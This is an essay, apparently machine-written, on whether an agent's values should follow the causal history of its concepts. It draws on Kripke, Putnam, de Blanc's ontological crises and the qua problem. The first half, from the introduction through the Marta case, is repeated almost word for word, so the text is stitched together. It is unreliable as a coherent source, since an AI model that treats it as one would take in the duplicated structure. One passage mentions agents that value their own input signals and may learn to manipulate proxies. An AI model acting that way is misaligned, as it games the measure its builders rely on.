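# Should a value follow whatever caused its concept? Causal-historical reference, the qua problem and valued objects

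## What would it mean for a value to follow the cause of its concept?

On causal-historical theories of reference, the name "Aristotle" stands for Aristotle because a chain of speakers, each of whom picked the name up from someone earlier, runs back to the man himself. It would still stand for him if most of what people now believe about him were false. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures from 1970, set out the view for names and for words like "gold", and Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973) did much the same for "water". Both works are about words, but people also value things under concepts, and a concept can outlive the picture of the world in which it arose. This raises the question of what the old value is now about. One answer extends the causal view to values, so that a value is about whatever caused the valuer to have the concept.

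### The diamond maker

Suppose engineers build an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as it can. The agent has a world-model, an account of what exists and how it behaves. At first the model is crude and lists diamond as a basic substance, a clear stone that scratches glass and that nothing else scratches. The agent scores an outcome by adding up the diamond in it. Then it learns chemistry. Its new model contains atoms, including carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Because the new model has no entry for diamond, the agent no longer has anything to count, though its goal hasn't changed.

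The agent needs a rule for carrying its goal over to the new model, because nothing in the old goal mentions carbon. To a human onlooker, it is obvious that diamond is carbon in that arrangement and that the agent should make that. But an agent that applied the goal literally would score every outcome in the new model at zero and have no reason to prefer one action to another. It might instead act entirely on the remote chance that the old model was right after all, since only then could its actions affect its score. The obvious answer also doesn't settle whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond, since carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons.

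De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this predicament an ontological crisis. An agent is in one when the terms in which it holds its values no longer appear in its new world-model. To get out, it needs a persistence rule, which determines which item in the new model, if any, an old value is now about.

De Blanc's own proposal maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and chooses the map so that each model, run through the translation, predicts the other's behaviour and sensory output as closely as possible. The agent then rates a new state by the old utility it expects under that distribution. In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, then finds that there are five squares. The best map de Blanc's program found matched the two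 ends with the two old ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to be at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation to use on large models.

De Blanc requires that the map depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the agent acquired its concepts. Two agents with the same old and new models would get the same translation, even if one had learned "diamond" from diamonds and the other from good glass imitations. Kripke and Putnam argue that what a word refers to depends partly on its history, and their reasons are the best case for a persistence rule that also takes history into account.

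### What makes a word stand for a thing

Reference is the relation between a representation and what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists names, mental states and pictures among the things that can refer, so a concept can refer just as a word can. According to Devitt's *Reference* (1998), the central question is what gives a term its reference.

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers held a view of names that they traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this view, a speaker associates a description with a name, such as "the last great philosopher of antiquity" with "Aristotle", and the name refers to whatever fits the description. Since speakers disagree about such descriptions and make mistakes, later versions used a cluster of descriptions. Kripke set out the cluster version as a list of theses in order to attack it. On that version, a name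 refers to the one object that has most, or a weighted majority, of the properties the speaker believes the thing to have. If no single object does, the name refers to nothing.

Kripke raises two problems for the description theory, ignorance and error. Plenty of people can say of the physicist Richard Feynman only that he was "a physicist or something". That description fits thousands of people, yet they are talking about Feynman when they use his name. Error is a worse problem, because the description then picks out the wrong person. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks us to suppose that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the description theory, everyone who has ever said "Gödel" with only the theorem in mind was talking about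 Schmidt. Kripke thinks it is plain that they were talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him.

The story is invented, but the same thing happens with real names. Most people who have heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano think he discovered the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, but Richard Dedekind did. Yet nobody concludes that "Peano" has been a name for Dedekind all along.

A defender of descriptions can retreat to a safer one, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replies that people must already be referring to Gödel in order to attribute the proof to him. If each of them fixes the reference by what the others attribute, the account is circular and the name never picks out a man. Kripke concedes that anyone can resolve to mean by "Gödel" whoever proved the theorem, and will then refer to Schmidt, but he says hardly anyone uses names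 this way. The concession will matter for values, where people may well have made such resolutions without noticing.

### Grounding and borrowing

What do speakers do, then, if they do not describe? Two things, and different people can do them centuries apart.

Someone first has to attach the word to the thing, a step called grounding. In the simplest case, parents name their newborn in front of people who see both the child and the naming, and this contact with the child lets them refer to it from then on. When contact is impossible, a description can ground the name. Kripke's example is Neptune, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain disturbances in the orbits of other planets. The description only attaches the name, so Neptune would still have been Neptune if something had knocked it off course a million years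 earlier and it had never disturbed those orbits.

Everyone else borrows the name from someone who already uses it. The parents talk about the child, a neighbour hears the name and starts to use it, and the neighbour's cousin picks it up in turn. Kripke adds one condition, that the person who learns the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person from whom he heard it. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. The borrower need not be able to recognise the bearer or remember correctly who told him the name. In one of Kripke's cases, a man picks up "Cicero" from people who use it for the Roman orator, but comes to think that he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. He still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain, whatever he remembers of it.

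Two refinements to this account affect what a value could inherit from it. Devitt stresses that people ground a name in its bearer at the christening and again each time they apply it to the bearer face to face, so a well-used name has many ties to its bearer. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, warns against misreading "causal theory" to mean that a word refers to whatever caused someone to utter it on a given occasion. A friend's question may cause me to say "Aristotle", but I am not referring to my friend or the question, because the causes that determine reference lie in the history of the name.

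### Water on Earth and on Twin Earth

Words for kinds of stuff work similarly, except that the person who grounds the word has only a sample and wants the word to cover everything like it. In a later lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines someone naming gold as the substance that the items over there, or almost all of them, belong to. "Almost all" leaves room for a few lumps of fool's gold in the pile, which people throw out once they recognize them. If the pile turns out to be a real mixture, he thinks people might say that there are two kinds of gold, or they might drop the word.

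Putnam argues for this view with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, down to a double of each inhabitant, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. This liquid looks and behaves like water. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth shared every belief about what they called "water", and we can suppose that they also had the same feelings and inner speech. Yet Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his double's referred to XYZ, so what goes on in a speaker's head cannot by itself fix the reference.

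Putnam argues from the act of pointing that "water" meant H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as this. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their nature, which may take centuries of research to discover. An Earthling who visited Twin Earth in 1750 would have been wrong to call the liquid in its lakes water, because it was a different liquid. But if the glass happens to hold gin, the speaker does not intend the definition to stand, because he assumed that the stuff in the glass was the same as most of what people around him call water. The longer version of the argument, in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975), adds that later research could overturn even a confident verdict about whether two samples are the same liquid.

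The Gödel and Twin Earth cases raise different problems for the description theory. In the Gödel case, the speaker's false belief picks out the wrong man. In the Twin Earth case, Oscar's beliefs about water can all be true and still fit two liquids equally well.

In the same paper, Putnam touches on valuing while explaining that most speakers rely on experts to tell gold from other metals, as he relies on others to tell an elm from a beech. He notes that gold matters to people for several reasons, one of which is that they want their wedding rings to be gold and not just look like gold. Most of these people could not tell the difference, but they still care about the metal itself, whatever its nature may be, and rely on others to find out whether they have it. Some people therefore already value what their concept refers to, even when they cannot identify it themselves.

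### Two persistence rules

Each account of reference gives a rule for values in an ontological crisis.

- **The description rule.** Take the properties that the agent believed the valued thing to have, weighted by how much they counted in the agent's idea of it. The value passes to the item in the new world-model that best fits them. If nothing fits well enough, or several things fit equally well, the value has no single object.
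- **The causal rule.** Let *H* be the history of the concept, the set of episodes in which the agent acquired the concept and used it: *H* = {*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ}. The value passes to the item in the new world-model that caused those episodes in the right way.

Under the causal rule, the agent uses its new model to investigate its own past. The diamond maker asks what, according to chemistry, was lying on the bench when the engineers first said "diamond", and what was in front of the camera when they took the photographs. The answer is carbon atoms in a certain lattice, so the goal now refers to that. The description rule gives the same result, since the carbon lattice is what is clear and hard and scratches glass. The two rules will agree for most discoveries, because the beliefs people form by looking at a thing are usually roughly true of it.

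The description rule and the causal rule give different answers in Oscar's case. Suppose he treasures water, wants there always to be plenty of it, and lives long enough to learn chemistry and hear about Twin Earth. Under the description rule, H₂O and XYZ both fit his concept of water, so his value either covers both or lacks a single object. Under the causal rule, his value was about H₂O from the start, and a lake of XYZ would not help satisfy it. It is less clear whether Oscar should care about the difference. If he treasured water because it quenches thirst, XYZ would serve him just as well, and it may be a mistake to let reference settle the matter at all.

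A friendship is a harder test of the rules. Marta has known Daniel for thirty years. She believes that he was the stranger who paid her school fees when her father lost his job, and that he wrote the unsigned poems that came through her door that winter. These are the first things she would mention if asked what she loves in him. In fact Viktor, whom she has never met, paid the fees and wrote the poems. If those two beliefs are the most important part of her idea of her friend, then on the description rule she has loved Viktor all along, and she should seek him out. On the causal rule she loves Daniel, the man she has shared dinners and telephone calls with. The case parallels Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt, with affection in place of a name, and the causal verdict looks right to me here as it does there.

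## What would it mean for a value to follow the cause of its concept?

According to causal-historical theories of reference, the name "Aristotle" stands for Aristotle because a chain of speakers, each of whom picked up the name from someone earlier, runs back to the man himself. It would still stand for him if most of what people now believe about him were false. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures from 1970, set out this view for names and for words like "gold", and Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973) did much the same for "water". Both works are about words, but people also value things, and they value them under concepts. A concept can outlive the picture of the world in which it arose, which raises the question of what the old value is now about. One answer extends the causal view to values and says that the value is about whatever caused the valuer to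 have the concept.

### The diamond maker

Suppose that engineers build an agent with a single goal, to make as much diamond as it can. The agent has a world-model, an account of what exists and how it behaves, which is crude at first. The model lists diamond as a basic substance, a clear stone that scratches glass and that nothing else scratches. The agent scores an outcome by adding up the diamond in it. Then it learns chemistry. Its new model contains atoms, including some carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Because the model has no entry for diamond, the agent still has its goal but no longer has anything to count.

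The agent needs a rule for carrying its goal into the new model, because nothing in the old goal mentions carbon, even though a human would find it obvious that diamond is carbon in that arrangement. An agent that applied the old goal literally would score every outcome in the new model at zero and have no reason to do one thing over another. Or it might act only on the remote chance that the old model was right, since only then could its actions affect its score. The obvious answer also leaves some cases undecided. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than carbon-12 but forms the same chemical bonds, so it is unclear whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

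De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this predicament an ontological crisis. It occurs when an agent's new world-model lacks the terms in which the agent holds its values. To resolve it, the agent needs a persistence rule, which determines which item in the new model, if any, an old value is now about.

De Blanc's own proposal maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, choosing the map so that the two models match as closely as possible in how they move between states and in what the agent would sense. The agent then rates each new state by its expected old utility under that distribution. In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, then finds that there are five squares. The best map the program found matched the two ends with the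 two old ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation to use on large models.

The map depends only on the structure of the two models, not on how the agent acquired its concepts. Two agents with the same old model and the same new model would therefore get the same translation, even if one had learned "diamond" from diamonds and the other from good glass imitations. By contrast, Kripke and Putnam argue that what a word refers to can depend on its history, and their reasons are the best case for a persistence rule that takes a concept's history into account.

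### What makes a word stand for a thing

Reference is the relation between a representation and what it represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names, mental states and pictures can all refer, so a concept can refer just as a word can. In *Reference*, Devitt (1998) identifies the central question as what makes a term refer to what it does.

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers held that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it, a view they traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. A speaker might associate "Aristotle" with "the last great philosopher of antiquity". Since speakers disagree about such things and make mistakes, later versions used a cluster of descriptions. Kripke wrote out the cluster version as a list of theses in order to attack it. On this version, if one object has most, or a weighted most,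 of the properties that the speaker believes the thing to have, that object is the referent. If no single object does, the name refers to nothing.

Kripke gives two arguments against the description theory, one from ignorance and one from error. The argument from ignorance is that many people can say of Richard Feynman only that he was "a physicist or something", which is true of thousands of people, yet they still refer to Feynman when they use his name. Error is worse for the theory, because the description then picks out the wrong person. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually proved it, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the description theory, everyone who had only the theorem in mind when they said "Gödel" would be referring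 to Schmidt. Kripke thinks they would plainly be referring to Gödel and have a false belief about him.

The story is invented, but there are real cases like it. Most people think of Giuseppe Peano as the mathematician who discovered the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, but Richard Dedekind discovered them. Nobody concludes that the name "Peano" has referred to Dedekind all along.

Changing the description to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof" does not save the description theory. People must already be referring to Gödel to attribute the proof to him, and if each of them fixes the reference by what all the others attribute, the reference is circular and never picks anyone out. Kripke concedes that anyone can decide to mean by "Gödel" whoever proved the theorem, and will then refer to Schmidt, but hardly anyone uses names this way. The concession will matter for values,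 because people may well have made decisions of that sort about them without noticing.

### Grounding and borrowing

What do speakers do, then, if they do not describe? Two things, and different people can do them centuries apart.

Someone first has to tie the word to the thing, which is called grounding. In the simplest case, parents name their newborn baby in front of other people, and everyone present can refer to the child from then on because they have had contact with it. When contact is impossible, a description can ground the name instead. The usual example is Neptune, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain disturbances in the orbits of others. Even then, the description only attaches the name. Neptune would still have been Neptune if something had knocked it off course a million years earlier and it had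 disturbed nothing.

Everyone else borrows the name from another speaker. The parents talk about the child, a neighbour hears the name and starts to use it, and the neighbour's cousin picks it up in turn. Kripke adds one condition, that the person who learns the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit a pet aardvark has reused the sound without borrowing the reference. The borrower need not be able to recognise the bearer or remember who told him the name, and he can even be wrong about who told him. A man might pick up "Cicero" from people who use it for the Roman orator, and later come to think that he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. He still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain rather than on his memory of it.

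Two refinements of the causal theory bear on what a value could inherit from it. Devitt stresses that people ground a name again each time they apply it to its bearer face to face, so a well-used name has many ties to its object besides the original christening. In *Theories of Reference*, Raatikainen warns that the label "causal theory" can mislead people into thinking that a word refers to whatever caused someone to utter it on a given occasion. The relevant causes are those in the history of the name. A friend's question may cause a speaker to say "Aristotle", but the speaker is not referring to the friend or the question.

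### Water on Earth and on Twin Earth

Words for kinds of stuff work similarly, except that the person who grounds the word has only a sample and wants the word to cover everything like it. In a later lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines someone naming gold as the substance that the items over there, or almost all of them, are made of. "Almost all" allows for a few lumps of fool's gold in the pile, which people throw out once they recognize them. If the pile turns out to be a real mixture, people might say that there are two kinds of gold, or they might drop the word.

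Putnam argues for this view with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, down to a double of each inhabitant, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. XYZ looks and behaves like water. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth shared every belief about the stuff each called "water", and we can even suppose that their feelings and inner speech were identical. Yet Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his double's referred to XYZ. So what goes on in a speaker's head cannot by itself determine what a word refers to.

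One argument that "water" was a word for H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen starts from how people define words by pointing. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as this. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their nature, which may take long research to discover. An Earthling on Twin Earth in 1750 would therefore have been wrong to call the liquid in its lakes water. The speaker also assumes that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what people around him call water, so if the glass holds gin, he does not intend the definition to stand. In the longer version of the argument, *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) adds that later research could overturn even a confident verdict that two samples are the same liquid.

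The Gödel and Twin Earth cases raise different problems for the description theory. In the Gödel case, the speaker's belief is false and picks out the wrong man. In the Twin Earth case, Oscar's beliefs about water can all be true, but they fit two liquids equally well.

Putnam also makes a passing remark about valuing in the 1973 paper, while explaining that most speakers leave it to experts to tell gold from other metals, just as he himself cannot tell an elm from a beech. He notes that gold matters to people for several reasons, one of which is that they want their wedding rings to be gold and not just look like gold. Most of these people could not tell the difference, but they still care about the metal itself, whatever its nature may be, and rely on others to find out whether they have it. So some human values already follow what a concept refers to, even when the valuer cannot identify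 it.

### Two persistence rules

Each account of reference gives a rule for values in an ontological crisis.

The description rule takes the properties the agent believed the valued thing to have and weights them by how much they counted in the agent's idea of it. The value passes to the item in the new world-model that best fits these weighted properties. If nothing fits well enough, or several items fit equally well, the value has no single object.

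Let *H* = {*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ} be the set of episodes in which the agent acquired or used the concept. Under the causal rule, the value passes to the item in the new world-model that caused the episodes in *H* in the right way.

To apply the causal rule, the agent has to use its new theory to investigate its own past. The diamond maker asks what, according to chemistry, was on the bench when the engineers first said "diamond" and in front of the camera when they took the photographs. The answer is carbon atoms in a certain lattice, so the goal transfers to that structure. The description rule also picks out the lattice, since that is what is clear and hard and scratches glass. The two rules will give the same result for most discoveries about most things, because beliefs that people form by looking at a thing are usually roughly true of it.

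The description rule and the causal rule give different results for Oscar. Suppose he treasures water, wants there always to be plenty of it, and lives long enough to learn chemistry and hear about Twin Earth. Under the description rule, his value could now be about either H₂O or XYZ, and nothing decides between them. Under the causal rule, it was about H₂O from the start, and a lake of XYZ does not satisfy it. It is less clear whether Oscar should care about the difference. If he treasured water because it quenches thirst, XYZ would serve him just as well, and it may be a mistake to let reference settle the question at all.

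A friendship is a harder test of the rules. Marta has known Daniel for thirty years. She believes that he anonymously paid her school fees when her father lost his job, and that he wrote the unsigned poems that came through her door that winter. These are the first things she would mention if asked what she loves in him. In fact Viktor, a man she has never met, did both. If those two beliefs count most in her idea of her friend, then on the description rule she has loved Viktor all along and should seek him out. On the causal rule she loves Daniel, the man she has shared dinners and phone calls with. The case is like that of Gödel and Schmidt, with affection in place of a name, and the causal verdict is about as hard to resist.

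Part of what Marta felt may still transfer to Viktor, because she was grateful to whoever paid the fees, and he paid them. This gratitude works like the name "Gödel" when a speaker has decided to use it for whoever proved the theorem. What had seemed a single attitude to Daniel therefore combined attachment to him with gratitude to an unknown benefactor, and only the attachment follows the causal rule.

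The description rule would pick Daniel if it gave enough weight to another of Marta's beliefs, that her friend was the man across the table at all those dinners. But this easy patch undermines the contrast with the causal rule. Kripke passes on a remark by the philosopher Robert Nozick that any theory stating the conditions for being a name's referent, without already using the notion of reference, yields a description that only the referent satisfies, namely that it meets those conditions. So a description rule that can use "whatever stands at the start of my concept's history" is the causal rule in other words. For the two rules to differ, the descriptions have to be the ordinary features that an agent would mention if asked what the valued thing was like.

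### What the causal rule leaves unset

Most of the difficulty lies in the phrase "caused those episodes in the right way." Each episode *e* has a chain of causes, *x*₁ → *x*₂ → … → *x*ₘ → *e*. For the rule to pick out a definite object, someone has to specify four things: a property *F* of the cause, a position *k* in the chain, a selection *H*′ of the episodes in *H*, and a condition *R* that a chain must meet. The value then passes to whatever is *F*, provided that the causes at position *k* share *F* across the episodes in *H*′ and the chains meet *R*. Changing any one of the four can yield a different value from the same history.

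*F* is hard to choose because the stone on the engineers' bench, which caused the agent's concept, was carbon in a lattice but also a crystal, a transparent solid, a gem and an expensive purchase. Devitt's example is a horse, which is also a mammal and a vertebrate, and may be a pet or an investment. It is therefore unclear why contact with horses should make "horse" a word for horses in particular. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as".

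The stone was also not the only cause. A mine and a dealer came before it in the chain, and the light it reflected, a pattern in a camera's sensor and an image file came after it. If *k* were at the image-file end of the chain, the agent would want images of diamonds, which it can have without any diamonds. De Blanc rejects agents that value their own inputs for a related reason. Their builders care about changes in the environment, and a signal inside the machine is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate.

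*H*′ matters whenever a concept's causal history involves more than one object. Marta read Viktor's poems and attributed them to Daniel, so some of the episodes behind her concept of Daniel trace back to Viktor. They are easy to discount against thirty years of dinners with Daniel, but the rule doesn't specify how many such episodes would make the concept refer to Viktor instead. Words sometimes change their reference completely. In an example of Gareth Evans's that Raatikainen retells, "Madagascar" was apparently once a name for part of the African mainland and now refers to the island.

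As for *R*, many chains connect a concept to something it is not about. A chain may lead from "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name today probably do not refer to him. If someone names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" and teaches the name to friends, their use of it has a real historical connection to the emperor, but one of the wrong type. Kripke did not say in general what the right type is. He offered a better picture than the description theory's, but he declined to turn it into exact conditions and allowed that nobody might ever find them.

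## Which of a thing's many properties does the value attach to?

Even if someone has settled the other three choices and traced a concept's history back to a definite thing, such as the stone on the engineers' bench, the value could still follow any of the stone's properties. Philosophers of language call this the qua problem and have argued about it since the early 1980s. Some of their answers carry over to values better than others.

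### Ten birds on a lake

Four-year-old Ines learns to love swans from ten birds on the lake behind her grandfather's house. He points and says "swan", and on Sundays they bring the birds lettuce. Then her family moves away. She still loves swans, but it is hard to say exactly what she loves.

Kim Sterelny named the qua problem in a 1983 paper on kind terms. In *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, Papic (2024) distinguishes three levels at which Sterelny found it. At the most basic level, Ines's contact with the birds does not determine whether she loves those particular birds, as people love their friends, or a property they share.

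If she loves an individual, such as the big male she calls Oskar, it is still unclear which individual that is. She has seen only the part of him above the water, and only for one year of his life. *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* (Douglas 2018) retells Devitt and Sterelny's example of a cat called Nana. The person who names Nana sees her briefly, perhaps only as the cat peers round a corner, yet the name stands for the whole cat over her whole life. Hardly anyone doubts this, but it is hard to explain why it is so. A value, however, sometimes does attach to only part of a thing's life or history. A man who says he loves Lisbon may love the Lisbon of his student years and feel nothing for the city as it is now, in which case he loves something like one period of the city's history.

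If Ines loves a property, the difficulty is to say which one. Each of the ten birds falls under every heading in this list:

| What Ines may have come to love | What it covers besides the ten birds |
|---|---|
| Swans of that lake | Their descendants there, and no swan anywhere else |
| Mute swans | The same orange-billed species elsewhere, but not the black swans of Australia |
| Swans | Every species of swan |
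| Waterfowl | Ducks and geese as well |
| Birds | Sparrows, hens and ostriches as well |
| Large white animals | Polar bears and some cows |
| Things her grandfather showed her | His stamps and his tomato plants |

If Ines, at sixty, wants to leave money to protect what she loves, each row would require a different will. A lawyer would ask her what she meant, but her answer would be a description. The causal rule was supposed to work without one, because she may be wrong about swans, just as most people are wrong about Peano.

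### More swans, and a duck

More experience can shorten the list of candidate kinds. Let *S* be the set of samples. A kind *K* stays on the list as long as every sample belongs to it, that is, as long as *S* ⊆ *K*. If Ines sees a swan on a river, "swans of that lake" drops off the list. If she sees a black swan at a zoo and her mother calls it a swan, "mute swans" and "large white animals" drop off too.

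However, a sample can only rule out a kind that doesn't include it, so samples never rule out a kind for being too broad. Suppose the right kind is *T*, and *B* is a broader kind that contains it. Every sample is in *T*, so every sample is also in *B*. Ines could meet every swan alive, and "bird" would still fit them all.

Non-examples, which philosophers call foils, rule out kinds that include them. When her grandfather points to a duck and says that it is not a swan, that one foil eliminates both waterfowl and birds. If *N* is the set of foils, *K* must satisfy both *S* ⊆ *K* and *K* ∩ *N* = ∅.

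Foils still leave many classes open. If there are *n* things that nobody has shown Ines as a swan or a non-swan, each could be in or out of the class, so 2ⁿ classes fit everything she has learned. With twenty such things, there are more than a million. Most of these classes are silly, such as the swans plus one particular heron in Peru, and a rule that only natural kinds qualify would exclude them. But she didn't learn that rule from swans or ducks, and it wouldn't exclude every rival. If she has never met a goose, she could still love swans and geese together, which zoologists recognise as a subfamily.

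Some foils are unavailable to speakers. Nobody on Earth in 1750 had encountered Twin Earth's XYZ, so nobody could have refused to call it water. The samples and foils that people had then fit "H₂O or XYZ" as well as they fit "H₂O".

Foils also have a qua problem. The duck is small and brown as well as being a duck, so Ines may think her grandfather is ruling out brown birds. Values raise a further problem because being unmoved by a duck, unlike denying that it is a swan, is not a judgment about what kind of thing it is. Ines may be cold towards the duck only because it once bit her.

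### The hot acid and the elephant

Defenders of a purely causal theory reply that a cause does not act through all of its properties equally, and that this is enough to pick one out. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, begins her survey of such replies with Sterelny's own 1983 answer. According to Sterelny, anyone who grounds a kind term must have in mind some of the sample's causal powers, as when someone thinks of a cat as a catcher of mice, and must be able to tell members of the kind from other things fairly reliably.

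Richard Miller objected in 1992 that this ability does not single out one kind. Someone who can pick out kangaroos can also pick out hopping marsupials, tourist attractions and sources of food, since kangaroos are all of these. Miller therefore turned to the cause of the ability. He proposed that a speaker can use her contact with a thing *x* to ground a term on the kind *Q* if *x*, as a member of *Q*, causes her to acquire a reliable ability to discriminate *Q*s. A kangaroo is also a marsupial, but contact with it disposes her to think "kangaroo" when she meets kangaroos, not when she meets marsupials in general. Miller added that the learner need not know which properties had this effect on her. Small children learn to respond differently to dogs and cats without any descriptions.

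Jutronić raises two objections. First, the formula is too demanding, because people can ground a term in a kind they cannot reliably recognise. Second, the words "as a member of *Q*" assume what needed explaining, because the animal in front of the speaker is both a kangaroo and a marsupial. Ines's case illustrates the first objection. If she now runs after geese with the same delight, she never learned to tell swans from geese. On Miller's formula, her love would then be for some mixed class or for nothing at all, which seems too harsh a conclusion to draw from a four-year-old's mistake.

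Max Deutsch gave a more general version of the causal reply in 2023. Suppose someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the liquid's heat, rather than its acidity, breaks the beaker. Nobody finds this puzzling, since causes always produce their effects in virtue of some of their properties and not others. Deutsch argues that naming works the same way. Adam meets a large creature in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". He says this because the creature is an elephant, not because it is loud, so "elephant" refers to elephants without any idea in Adam's head having to select that property.

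In a reply to Deutsch, Papic states the test of causal relevance that the argument seems to depend on. Suppose a cause *c* is *F* and its effect *e* is *G*.

- *F* is causally relevant if *e* would not have been *G* had *c* not been *F*.
- *F* is causally irrelevant if *e* would still have been *G* had *c* not been *F*.

The beaker would have survived if the liquid had been cold, so heat is relevant. It would have broken even if the liquid had not been acidic, so acidity is irrelevant. In Adam's case, being an elephant is relevant if he would not have spoken had the thing been something else, and its loudness is irrelevant if he would have said the same of a quiet elephant.

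According to Papic, too many properties pass the test of causal relevance. The beaker also broke because its glass was thin, because of its shape and because of the air pressure in the room. This doesn't matter when explaining a breakage, which can have any number of causes. But if causal relevance is to give a word one referent, every property except one has to fail the test. Being an elephant may pass, but so does the creature's size, since Adam would have named nothing had it been microscopic. Its position in front of him rather than on the other side of the globe also passes, as do intermediate steps such as his seeing it. Distinguishing the cause of an event from its background conditions would not help. People say that a candle caused the house fire and leave out the oxygen, but that choice reflects their interests, and it would be odd if the reference of "elephant" varied with the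 interests of whoever was explaining Adam's behaviour.

Adam's own intention passes the test too, because he would not have named anything had he been out hunting with no thought of naming. Whether elephanthood passes can also depend on what he intended. If he had set out to call the next animal he met an "elephant", whatever it was, he would have given a mouse the same name. Deutsch grants that some intention has to be present but holds that its content plays no part in fixing the referent. Papic answers that a theorist who relies on causal relevance alone has no ground for excluding the content, and that if it is included, it looks like the best candidate for fixing the referent.

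This reply shows that the test can't choose a single property, but not that the content of the intention does the choosing, since the properties that pass might be narrowed down in some other way. The test's verdict also depends on what would have been there instead, which makes the purely causal answer even harder to use for values. If Oscar's glass had held gin instead of H₂O, he would not have called the liquid water. But if it had held XYZ, he would have called it water and treasured it just the same. On that second comparison, being H₂O is irrelevant, which contradicts the verdict about Twin Earth that made the causal theory attractive.

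The test does even worse with Ines, because what causes someone to love a thing is often not part of what she loves. She might well have loved the birds if they had been pelicans, but she might not have cared about any bird if her grandfather hadn't been there. His company therefore passes the test and the birds' being swans fails it, yet it would be strange to tell her at sixty that her love of swans was really a love of things her grandfather showed her.

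### Help from the namer's own idea

By 1987 Devitt and Sterelny had concluded that causal contact alone does not fix what a term refers to. In *Language and Reality* they suggested that the person who grounds a term must, at some level, think of the thing in front of her under a general category such as "animal" or "material object". On this hybrid theory, causal contact and a true description of the thing's general category fix the reference together. *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds* lists several other works that give the speaker's mental states a role, because the original causal theory could not determine whether a term grounded in a sample of water refers to water, to liquid or to hydrogen compounds.

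In a hybrid theory, unlike the old description theory, the category does not have to single out the referent. If someone points at a tiger and thinks "that animal species", the category fits a vast number of species. It rules out the tiger's stripes, its shape and the afternoon of the sighting as referents, and the person's causal contact with the tiger then picks out tigers from among the species. Devitt and Sterelny require only the people who ground a term to have a true category in mind. People who borrow the term don't need one, so those who believed that whales were fish could still talk about whales.

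The category does have to exclude something. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, points out that "that thing" excludes nothing and "that physical thing" hardly anything. If Ines thought "bird" when her grandfather pointed, that rules out the polar bears and the stamps, but mute swans, swans and waterfowl all remain. If she thought "species of bird", then she loves mute swans, because all ten belonged to that species. But few four-year-olds have the idea of a species. The category gives a single answer only if it includes the level of generality, and Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, doubt that there is always a level to name. Levels make sense if all kinds form a single hierarchy, but scientific kinds often cut across each other. Newtonian fluids, for example, belong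 to the classifications of both physics and chemistry.

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher worked out a more detailed hybrid theory in 2000, which Schloeder quotes in full in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*. A kind term comes with a range of samples, a range of foils and a list of properties φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ that people in the community can use. Every sample has all of the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The term refers to everything that has the inner constitution that helps to cause each listed property in each sample and that none of the foils has. The people who introduce the term need not know what this constitution is, but they must be right that there is one.

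Gold shows what the causal clause adds. Natural gold consists of a single isotope, gold-197, so every sample anyone pointed to was both gold and gold-197, and no foil was a different isotope of gold. The samples and foils therefore don't determine whether "gold" refers to the element or the isotope. But people picked gold out by properties such as being soft and easy to draw into wire, which depend on its electrons, and so on the number of protons in the nucleus. The number of neutrons makes almost no difference. The common cause of these properties is therefore atomic number 79, and "gold" refers to the element.

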